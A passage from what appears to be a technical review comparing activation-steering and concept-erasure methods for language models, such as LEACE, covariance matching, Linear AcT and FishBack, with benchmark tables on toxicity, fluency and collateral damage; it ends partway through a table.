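| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models, which is good evidence for preferring the smaller of two edits with the same goal. However, the two edits differ in more than size, because SAL has no bias term and therefore also changes the mean activation. When Uppaal and colleagues left out their centring step, their edit removed the mean and broke GPT-2, so some of SAL's extra damage may have the same cause.

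Even the smallest edit was very destructive. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose by 1.04 bits per byte. At roughly four bytes per token, that is nearly 3 nats per token, about thirty times the largest rise that Uppaal and colleagues reported for their centred edit. Three of the Pythia models ended up worse than the predictor that ignores context. The smallest edit that achieves a goal can still ruin the model if the goal is to remove something its predictions depend on.

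Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information, because removing random directions instead did almost no harm. This control removes the same number of directions but doesn't match the size of the change. About 17 random directions out of 4,096 hold only 0.4 per cent of an activation's squared length on average, and the part-of-speech directions probably hold more.

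Erasing a label at a single layer can do much less harm. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but the later layers of a frozen language model can't adapt in this way.

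In early scrubbing experiments, LEACE also made activations grow without limit at certain layers in some models, until the model produced no valid numbers. Unlike an ordinary projection, LEACE can lengthen an activation. In the four-point example, it turns an unusual activation (10, 0) into (10, 10), whereas the projection leaves it unchanged. LEACE is the smaller edit on average over the texts used for fitting, but it may be the larger edit for an activation unlike those. The exact formula can't increase the variance of any number on the fitting data, so the growth presumably came from unusual activations or numerical error. Belrose and colleagues solved the problem by mixing in some of the ordinary projection wherever the total variance would have grown.

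### Matching the mean and covariance of a target class

Singh and colleagues argue that erasure is the wrong goal for toxicity. A model that can't recognize toxic text might even write more of it. They therefore move toxic activations towards the non-toxic class and leave the non-toxic ones unchanged.

If the goal is only to make the two class means equal, the smallest edit adds μ' − μ to every toxic activation, where μ is the toxic mean and μ' the non-toxic mean. The average squared change equals the squared length of the average change plus the variance of the change. Making the means equal requires an average change of μ' − μ, and the variance is zero when every activation moves by the same vector. This theoretically justifies difference-of-means steering vectors such as those of CAA. As with LEACE, the result holds for every distance with a fixed M.

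Their second edit also matches the covariance. With Σ and Σ' for the covariance matrices of the toxic and non-toxic classes, it is

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ' Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2), with b = μ' − Aμ.

The covariance condition AΣAᵀ = Σ' does not determine A on its own, although Singh and colleagues write in their proof that it does. In one dimension, for instance, both σ'/σ and −σ'/σ satisfy it, where σ and σ' are the standard deviations of the two classes. Minimising the distance selects the solution that keeps the new activation as strongly correlated with the old one as possible, which is the symmetric matrix above. This matrix is also the optimal transport map between two normal distributions, the map that turns one into the other with the least squared movement. In more than one dimension, a different distance would generally give a different A.

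Suppose one number in the activation, h, has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in toxic text, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in non-toxic text. Matching the mean gives h − 3, which turns a toxic value of 9 into 6, four standard deviations above the non-toxic mean. Matching the mean and standard deviation gives 0.5h − 0.5, which turns 9 into 4, two standard deviations above the non-toxic mean. The second edit changes the activations slightly more, with a mean squared change of 10 instead of 9, but its results look more like real non-toxic activations.

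Singh and colleagues tested both edits on the last hidden activation before the output in GPT-2 large. They edited only activations closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The model generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic scorer, and measured their perplexity with GPT-2 XL. Maximum toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. Diversity is the type-token ratio, computed for single words, word pairs and word triples.

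| Version | Maximum toxicity | Toxic probability | Perplexity | Change, nats per token | Diversity (1, 2, 3 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | – | 0.58, 0.85, 0.85 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | +0.13 | 0.58, 0.85, 0.85 |
| Mean and covariance | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.70 | +0.22 | 0.54, 0.84, 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 | +0.10 | 0.56, 0.84, 0.84 |

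Matching the covariance as well reduced toxicity further, but perplexity rose more and the vocabulary became somewhat less varied. With either edit, log-perplexity rose by about 0.014 nats for each percentage point drop in toxic probability, so the more elaborate edit gave more control at the same rate of fluency loss. DExperts did better on both toxicity and perplexity, though it needs specially trained models. The smallest closed-form edit is therefore not necessarily the least harmful way to reduce toxicity. Some of the rise in perplexity may occur because Singh and colleagues fitted the edits on the last tokens of complete sentences but applied them at every step of generation, a mismatch they acknowledge.

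### Linear AcT: one small map for each number

A full covariance matrix is hard to estimate from a few hundred texts. Rodríguez and colleagues avoid the problem with Linear AcT (activation transport), which fits a separate map to each number in the activation. They record that number's values on n source texts and n target texts, sort both lists, pair the values by rank, and fit a straight line ωa + β to the pairs.

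In one dimension, pairing sorted values is optimal transport. If the source values are 1 and 3 and the target values are 2 and 6, the sorted pairing has a squared cost of 1 + 9 = 10, while the crossed one costs 25 + 1 = 26. The fitted line is 2a, which turns 1 into 2 and 3 into 6. In general,

ω = Σ ãb̃ / Σ ã² and β = m_b − ωm_a,

where m_a and m_b are the two means, and ã and b̃ are the sorted values minus their means. (The paper prints Σ b̃² in the denominator, which is not the least-squares solution.)

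The maps ignore correlations between numbers, so they match each number's average and roughly its spread, but not the covariance. Rodríguez and colleagues fit them layer by layer, as in concept scrubbing. To remove a concept, they edit a value only if it lies within the range seen in the source texts, because the fitted line is unreliable elsewhere. (With this restriction the edit is no longer affine everywhere and doesn't fold exactly into the weights.)

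They argue that a strength of 1, which applies the full map, should be the natural setting for every model and task. When they used Linear AcT to make Gemma2-2B write about seven chosen concepts, the concepts were most evident at a strength of about 1, where a judge model detected them in 87 per cent of sentences. At higher strengths, the perplexity of the generated text rose quickly and the concepts became less evident. With an edit that only shifts the means, the concepts were most evident at a strength of about 2.5.

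A classifier scored the toxicity of each model's continuations of 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The table also gives reference-text perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and generated-text perplexity measured with Mistral 7B. ActAdd is the single-pair method Activation Addition. AURA weakens the neurons that respond most selectively to toxic text, ITI-C shifts activations across the boundary of a linear classifier, and Mean-AcT uses only the difference in means.

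| Model | Edit | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, generated | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| | ActAdd | 3.96 | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0 |
| | AURA | 2.12 | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0 |
| | ITI-C | 0.74 | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6 |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
| | Linear AcT | 0.56 | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
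| | ActAdd | 5.57 | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5 |
| | AURA | 1.90 | 9.52 | 6.05 | 65.5 |
| | ITI-C | 1.60 | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7 |
| | Mean-AcT | 1.38 | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
| | Linear AcT | 1.35 | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

Linear AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 in Gemma and 4.3 in Llama, while log-perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 0.05 nats per token in both models. The selection rule partly guarantees that this rise is small. For each method, Rodríguez and colleagues report results at the best type of layer, using the strength with the lowest toxicity among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. The rule does not limit changes in log-perplexity on generated text, which rose by 0.18 nats per token in Gemma and 0.10 in Llama, or in MMLU scores, which fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama.

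Mean-AcT reduced toxicity as much as Linear AcT, within the variation between runs. It did less damage on all three measures in Gemma and about the same in Llama. Rodríguez and colleagues proposed Linear AcT because a constant shift, such as Mean-AcT's, can move activations outside their natural range, but these results show no benefit from Linear AcT's more faithful map. The results fit the least-distance view better, since a constant shift is the smallest edit that matches the means.

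### When a shorter edit does more harm

Distance is only a proxy for how much the model's behaviour changes, which is what matters. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the later layers are three times as sensitive to the first as to the second. A small edit (δ₁, δ₂) then changes the output by ½(9δ₁² + δ₂²) nats of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose also that the target property depends on the sum of the two numbers, and the goal is to raise that sum by 0.2. All four edits in the table do this.

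| Edit | Length | Change in output (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.050 |
| (0.02, 0.18) | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.180 |

The shortest edit changes the output almost three times as much as the best one, which is 28 per cent longer. The last two edits have the same length, but one changes the output nine times as much as the other.

Real models have far larger differences of this kind. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, study vectors added just before the step that turns activations into token scores. For small edits, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the changes in token scores, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Slightly raising the score of a token with probability 1/2 therefore produces about 250 times as much KL divergence as the same rise for a token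 with probability 1/1,000. Raising all scores equally produces none, however long the vector is.

Keeping an edit short still limits how much it can change the model's output distribution. Entesari and colleagues prove that the KL divergence caused by an edit at this point in the model is at most ½σ²‖u‖², where u is the added vector and σ is the largest factor by which the output matrix stretches any vector. The actual divergence can be far below this bound and differs between vectors of the same length.

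Distance also depends on arbitrary choices of scale. Storing one number in the activations at ten times its size and dividing the weights applied to it by ten would change the distances between activations but not the output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) raises this objection to basing steering on ordinary distance, and recommends measuring an edit by how much it changes the output.

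Much of this objection does not apply to LEACE and mean matching, because they are optimal for every fixed M, including one that weights the first number nine times as heavily. Belrose and colleagues point out that M can stand for a local approximation to KL divergence. But a real model's sensitivities vary from one activation to the next, so no single M describes them all. The objection applies more directly to matching covariances, where the optimal edit depends on M, and to any goal that leaves a choice of direction.

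### FishBack and distance measured at the output

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, compute the sensitivities from the model itself. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at the edited layer alters the final activation, and H the covariance of the tokens' output vectors under the model's current prediction. Then a small edit δ changes the output by approximately

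½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

The goal is to raise a concept score by ρ, which they write as qᵀδ = ρ, where q is the direction in which the score rises fastest. A Lagrange multiplier turns the problem into Gδ = νq for some number ν. Choosing ν to meet the goal gives

δ = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

In the two-number example, q is (1, 1), G has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the formula gives (0.02, 0.18). In practice G is nearly singular, so Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it. In GPT-2 small, the sensitivities in G fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions.

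Wang and colleagues tested the method on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They steered each text until the new form had a set probability, between 0.3 and 0.9, then measured the unintended change as the KL divergence among all the other tokens. The table shows how many times larger this change was with other methods, as a median over cases where both methods reached the target. The figures for the two 8B models cover early and middle layers.

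| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Affine steering of Singh and colleagues | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with ordinary distance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best other method in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack's advantage over Singh and colleagues' steering comes partly from its easier goal, not only from the distance it uses. Mean matching fixes the average change in all 4,096 numbers of a Llama activation, which leaves no freedom to avoid sensitive directions, whereas FishBack fixes only the concept score and can choose among thousands of directions. The version with ordinary distance isolates the effect of the distance, because its goal and the rest of its procedure are the same. It caused 1.3 to 2.5 times as much unintended change as FishBack, which is direct evidence that the smallest edit in the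 ordinary sense isn't the least disruptive one. At the deepest layers tested in the 8B models, about three quarters of the way up, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues get these gains by calculating a new direction for each activation and recalculating it as the activation moves, so the edit is no longer a fixed map. On the 8B models, each case takes a few hundred partial runs of the network, even with an approximation.

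The test is also narrow. Changing a verb form is a much simpler task than reducing toxicity, and Wang and colleagues measured only the next token, not the fluency of longer texts. A low KL divergence suggests that the model behaves much as before, but a high one does not necessarily mean worse text, because swapping one synonym for another also raises it.

Entesari and colleagues tested longer outputs. Their method optimises a separate set of vectors for each prompt and penalises the vectors' effect on the output instead of their size. On four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, its diversity and coherence scores were comparable to those of sampling many answers and keeping the best. They prove that the penalty closely matches the vectors' effect on a whole text when the vectors are small, but give no such guarantee for large ones.

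## The view that control and damage rise together

Most results so far come from people testing their own new edits on tasks that suited those edits. Broad comparisons across many methods and target properties are less favourable. Edits that change a model's behaviour more also tend to do more collateral damage, and an ordinary instruction in the prompt often achieves a similar change with much less damage. If this pattern is general, the damage is largely an unavoidable result of controlling behaviour with these edits.

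Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for these comparisons in *AxBench*. They used hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and computed each edit from 144 example texts. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B then had to follow everyday instructions while working the concept into their answers. Prompting scored best, fine-tuning came second, and nearly all the activation edits scored lower. On a separate task, recognising whether a text contains the concept, difference-of-means vectors were among the best methods. A vector can therefore identify a concept accurately and still be a poor way to make the model express it, which casts some doubt on the idea that careful estimation is enough.

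Edits based on sparse autoencoder features also did badly in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute that result in *Steering LLMs?*. When they selected and labelled the features with their own supervised procedure, the edits performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. So a low ranking may be due more to the choice of direction than to adding it.

### How SteerScope adds up the damage

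Yang and colleagues created SteerScope, a suite that measures nine kinds of damage in addition to AxBench's two, lost fluency and irrelevant answers. They ran it on 23 methods, including two forms of prompting and two of fine-tuning, using the instruction-tuned versions of the same two Gemma-2 models. For each of 500 concepts, another language model wrote 72 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept.

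SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures the target effect, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each response 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects. GPT-4o-mini also scores two of these, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The other nine cover MMLU, easy mathematics problems, language understanding, following exact instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The last three metrics measure transfer to other languages and dependence on the training examples.

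For each side-effect metric j, the degradation is

d_j = (score before the edit − score after it) / s_j,

with the sign reversed for metrics on which lower is better. The divisor s_j is the length of the scale, which is 2 for the two judge scores and 1 for the rest. The composite side effect is the plain average,

D = (d₁ + … + d₁₁) / 11,

so a value of 0.10 means that the eleven scores worsened by an average of 10 per cent of their scales. An improvement on one metric cancels a loss on another.

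The composite isn't very sensitive to fluency loss. A loss of 0.26 points gives d = 0.13 and adds only 0.012 to the composite. If an edit reduced fluency from a perfect 2 to 0 and changed nothing else, the composite would be only 0.09.

The ranking of methods also depends on the metric. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on each of the eleven metrics and found that the rankings agreed only partly. They agreed more on the 9B model than on the 2B model. The ranking for refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. "Damage" therefore covers several different losses, which need not all have the same cause.

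### What the comparison with prompting shows

The main prompting baseline uses a language model to write a short instruction for each concept and places it before the user's request. On both Gemma models, no activation edit expressed the concept more strongly than this baseline without a larger composite side effect. The strongest edit, A-PSR, learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token at every layer. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. For methods with adjustable strength, concept expression and the composite side effect generally both grew as strength increased.

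Edits still have some advantages over prompting. A-PSR has a stronger effect than the prompt but does more damage, a tradeoff some users might accept. A prompt also has no coefficient that users can raise to strengthen its effect. The prompting baseline needs a model that follows instructions, so it isn't an alternative for GPT-2 or the other base models on which Uppaal and colleagues tested ProFS.

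Weighting the eleven metrics equally could be seen as arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often some edit beat the prompt on both target effect and weighted damage. When all sets of weights were equally likely, an edit did so in 0.17 per cent of draws for the 2B model and 0.08 per cent for the 9B model. When the draws favoured weightings concentrated on a few metrics, the figures were about 11 and 8 per cent. The result is therefore robust unless one cares about only one or two kinds of damage.

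The table shows how much selected methods changed each judge score on English prompts, compared with the unedited model. Each score runs from 0 to 2, and the results are for the strength that gave each method its best combined score. ReFT-r1 and SSV are single vectors learned by gradient descent on example responses, and the linear probe is a vector learned by classifying activations. PCA uses the direction in which activations for the concept vary most.

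| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |
| A-PSR (all layers) | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| S-PSR (layer 20 only) | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.377 | 1.223 | 0.326 | 0.142 |
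| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 |
| SSV | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 | 0.193 | 0.698 | 0.255 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.117 | 0.234 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |
| PCA | 0.244 | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.174 |
| Difference of means, shuffled labels | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.026 |

On the 2B model, the difference-of-means vector increased concept expression a third as much as the prompt did and reduced fluency nearly twenty times as much. The vector reduced fluency by 0.83 points for each point of concept expression gained, compared with 0.015 for the prompt. On the 9B model, the vector's loss per point was smaller, at 0.30, but still well above the prompt's 0.04.

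The fixed prompt tells the model to use content related to the concept even if it makes no sense in the answer. On the 9B model, this prompt produced the largest concept gain of any method. It lowered relevance by half a point but did not reduce fluency. The task itself therefore seems to cause some of the loss of relevance, because an answer about tax returns that must also mention the Golden Gate Bridge will stray from the question whichever method is used. The task doesn't require a loss of fluency, and the large fluency losses occur only with the activation edits.

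The training data may contribute to these losses. The instructions for the positive examples called for a response related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", while the negative examples only had to be natural answers. If the positive examples read less smoothly, a difference of means would contain some of that awkwardness along with the concept, just as a preference vector picks up style. Yang and colleagues took these instructions from AxBench, so both comparisons may understate how well difference-of-means vectors could perform with cleaner pairs.

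The judge also adds uncertainty, though probably only a little for averages. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 responses each. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's, so single scores are noisy, but each English figure for the methods in the table averages 1,000 responses. The responses stop at 128 tokens, so the scores miss any repetition that sets in later.

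### Learned and training-free directions

Yang and colleagues conclude that directions computed without training generally offer a worse tradeoff between control and damage than learned ones. They suggest this is because gradient training on responses accounts for the edit's effect on the text, whereas a mean or a principal component reflects only how the activations are arranged. This explanation fits the weak results of the linear probe, which is trained only to classify activations, and the AxBench finding that difference-of-means vectors are good detectors.

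SSV, which learns its vector from the text of example responses, is an exception to the rule. On the 9B model it achieved less than the difference of means and did more damage. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because A-PSR edits all layers and LoRA changes four, while the training-free methods edit one. Restricting A-PSR's approach to layer 20 raised its fluency loss on the 2B model from 0.068 to 0.377, which is worse than the difference of means, though with a much larger concept gain. Spreading an edit over many layers may therefore matter as much as learning it.

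The choice of layer may favour the learned methods. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for all single-layer edits because earlier work on three of the learned methods had used it. That layer is 77 per cent of the way up the 2B model and 48 per cent of the way up the 9B model. The difference of means did better on the 9B model, but one can't tell from this experiment whether the cause was the model's size or the edit's relative depth. A layer chosen to suit the difference of means might have improved its score on both models.

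More data would probably not have improved the difference of means much. On the 9B model, it kept a relatively large part of its full effect with a few examples, whereas A-PSR and ReFT-r1 needed many more. This agrees with the evidence from ProFS that sampling error isn't the main problem.

The vector with shuffled labels had almost no effect on concept expression or fluency. Unless both vectors have the same length after scaling, this result doesn't support the conclusion that damage comes only from meaningful directions, because the difference between two random halves of a dataset is usually much shorter than the difference between two real classes.

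Some weak edits even improved scores on unrelated tests. On the 2B model, certain concept vectors at low strength raised MMLU accuracy, and reversing the vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance helped, the reversed vectors should have raised accuracy too. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to overlap between the concept and the skills the test needs. Overlap with a different concept could lower scores, so an edit's side effects depend on the concept it adds as well as its strength.

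### More damage without more control

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using the same vectors and strengths. The table shows the change from English to the average of these four languages, with each result measured against the unedited model in the same language.

| Model | Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
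| 2B | Difference of means | 0.314 → 0.309 | 0.265 → 0.606 | 0.260 → 0.578 |
| 2B | Prompt written for the concept | 0.957 → 1.029 | 0.111 → 0.197 | 0.014 → 0.016 |
| 9B | Difference of means | 0.457 → 0.536 | 0.379 → 0.666 | 0.138 → 0.202 |
| 9B | Prompt written for the concept | 1.084 → 1.083 | 0.038 → 0.079 | 0.042 → 0.031 |

On the 2B model, the vector's effect on the concept stayed the same, but its fluency loss more than doubled. Results for other methods were similar. Of the 13 methods with a reasonable effect on that model, including prompting and fine-tuning, 11 had a larger relevance loss and 9 had a larger fluency loss.

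An edit tested in English can do more damage when it is deployed in another language. This also counts against a strict link between control and damage, because the strength was constant and the control hardly changed. The extra damage must therefore come from how the vector interacts with the new inputs. A vector computed from English text may also push the model towards English words, which would disturb a Korean sentence far more than an English one.

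### Fifty behaviours on one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested a wider range of behaviours on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to imitating Marie Curie, and added them at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100. Average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for prompting in two models.

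Steering did not always give more control in return. The table compares how strongly the model showed the target behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift the model's general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to play a particular person. For public figures, then, steering with these vectors would make the text less coherent and produce a worse imitation than a one-line prompt does.

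Their results also show that control and damage rose together only up to a point. As they raised the coefficient from 1 to 20, coherence and relevance fell throughout, but the target behaviour first became stronger, then weaker. It presumably weakened because incoherent text can't express a personality.

The figure of 49.3 probably understates what a careful user would get. Bas and Novak describe it as an average across all trials, and if these include the highest coefficients, at which coherence approached zero, a sensible setting would score better. The relevance judge also penalised hallucination, which was one of the behaviours they were trying to produce, so some successes were counted as damage. For the one persona they illustrate, a vegan, more examples allowed a higher coefficient before quality collapsed, so a better estimate of the steering direction did improve the trade-off between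 control and quality.

### Losses on benchmarks

Fluency and relevance scores depend on a judge's opinion, but similar losses appear on tests with fixed answers. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) added vectors for eight behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, and tested the models on four unrelated benchmarks. They fixed each method's strength at the value that gave the most control. ITI again uses a linear classifier, and PCA here uses the main axis of the differences within pairs. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the eight behaviours.

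| Model | Method | RACE (reading) | MMLU | OpenBookQA (science) | GLUE (language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | CAA | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| | ITI | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| | PCA | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | CAA | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| | ITI | −3.0 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| | PCA | −4.1 | +0.4 | −4.0 | −3.1 |

Although CAA, the simplest method, did almost no damage, Ding and colleagues say it gives too little control. On the refusal task, it lowered benchmark accuracy by no more than the permitted 2 points in any of four models, but it failed their control test in all four. The test is strict, requiring the probability of the target answer to reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15, among other conditions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA raised the probability from 0.65 to 0.77, which is useful but just short of the required rise.

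ITI reached the same probability of 0.77 on that task but lost 11.25 points of average benchmark accuracy, while CAA gained 1.5. By this measure, the two added vectors gave equal control with very different damage, which is hard to explain if damage depends only on the amount of control. Ding and colleagues suggest that ITI's vector overlaps more with directions the model needs for the benchmarks, but the overlaps they report, 0.086 and 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, are too similar to account for the difference. Another possible explanation is that the edits differed in size. The coefficients were 20 for ITI and 1 for CAA, but they don't give the lengths of the resulting changes.

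Damage can also occur without any control, as it did with PCA. For hallucination on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the PCA vector lowered the probability of the target answer from 0.59 to 0.36. A principal component has no natural sign, so the vector may have pointed the wrong way. The search covered coefficients from −2 to 24, which left little room to correct this with a negative coefficient.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found much larger losses with Goodfire's Auto Steer, a commercial tool. Auto Steer selects sparse autoencoder features that distinguish examples of the target behaviour from other examples, then optimises their values, so it isn't a closed-form edit. They used it to steer Llama models towards 14 styles, such as "funny" or "concise", while the models reasoned in writing through 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini scored style and coherence, each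 out of 5.

| Condition | 8B: style | 8B: coherence | 8B: accuracy (%) | 70B: style | 70B: coherence | 70B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5 |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9 |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4 |
| Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0 |

The larger model lost less, but its 12-point drop is still serious, so the problem isn't confined to small models like those in SteerScope. Accuracy fell most for styles absent from the ordinary answers. On the 8B model, it fell to 32.2 per cent with the humorous edit but stayed at 60.8 per cent with the concise one. Some of the lost accuracy comes from badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response without a properly marked answer as wrong.

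They consider prompting the best overall balance. On the 70B model, though, the prompt raised the style score by only 0.02, which is partly why it did no harm. They also tested the tool only at its default strength, and a lower one might have kept part of the effect with much less damage.

The last row is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the view. On the 8B model, adding the prompt to the edit increased the style score and recovered nearly 7 points of accuracy, so control rose while damage fell. An instruction may give the model a sensible way to be funny in an exam answer, which a change to its activations doesn't provide.

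### How far the pattern extends

The 23 methods in SteerScope include neither a closed-form projection such as ProFS nor a fitted transport map such as Linear AcT. Its main training-free edit is the plain difference of means, without centring or any attempt to protect other information. The finding that training-free directions do worse is therefore weak evidence about the more careful edits that Uppaal, Rodríguez and their colleagues propose.

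Nearly all the evidence also concerns concept injection, whereas reducing toxicity is concept removal. Removal can also do damage. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares edits meant to suppress stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The edits suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and this difference was not visible in the aggregate scores.

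## The view that the damage comes from applying one fixed map to every input

A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whether the activation needs a large correction or none. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed strength therefore over-corrects some inputs and under-corrects others. If they are right, an edit that depends on the activation it changes could achieve the same control with less damage.

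### Spoiled answers and unnatural activations

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, counted how often adding a fixed vector turns right answers into wrong ones. They tested a version of ITI that adds a difference of class means to the outputs of selected attention heads, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with correct and incorrect answers. Before the edit, Llama2-7B-Chat chose the correct answer to 29.6 per cent of the test questions. At ITI's recommended strength of 15, the edit corrected 9 per cent of the wrong answers and made 7 per cent of the right ones wrong. At a strength of 200, it corrected 20 per cent of the wrong answers and made 68 per cent of the right ones wrong.

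The second result is weaker evidence of over-correction than it looks, because many of the answers spoiled at a strength of 200 probably came from a model that no longer worked at all. At a strength of only 50, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text had already risen nearly tenfold.

A fixed vector can also produce activations that the model never produces by itself. Pham and Nguyen found that activations at the same layer have roughly the same length in three models, and they argue that a large added vector breaks this regularity. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) argues more broadly that linear steering treats all regions of the activation space as equally valid, regardless of which activations occur naturally. If natural activations lie near a curved surface, a straight path between two of them leaves that surface. On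 a circle of radius 5, for example, the midpoint between (5, 0) and (0, 5) is (2.5, 2.5), whose length is about 3.5.

### Editing only on the wrong side of a boundary

The simplest remedy is to leave acceptable activations alone, as Singh and colleagues did when they edited only activations closer to the toxic mean. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) developed two such edits in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. Both project the activation h onto a unit vector v, giving ρ = vᵀh, and change h only if ρ is below a boundary m.

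Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves such an activation to a fixed target s:

h' = h + (s − ρ)v, with s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺,

where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ for examples of the desired behaviour. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary:

h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v.

With α = 1, StMP reflects the activation across the boundary. The table compares the two edits to a fixed shift of 4 when the boundary is at 0 and the target is 5.

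| ρ before the edit | Fixed shift | StTP | StMP, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
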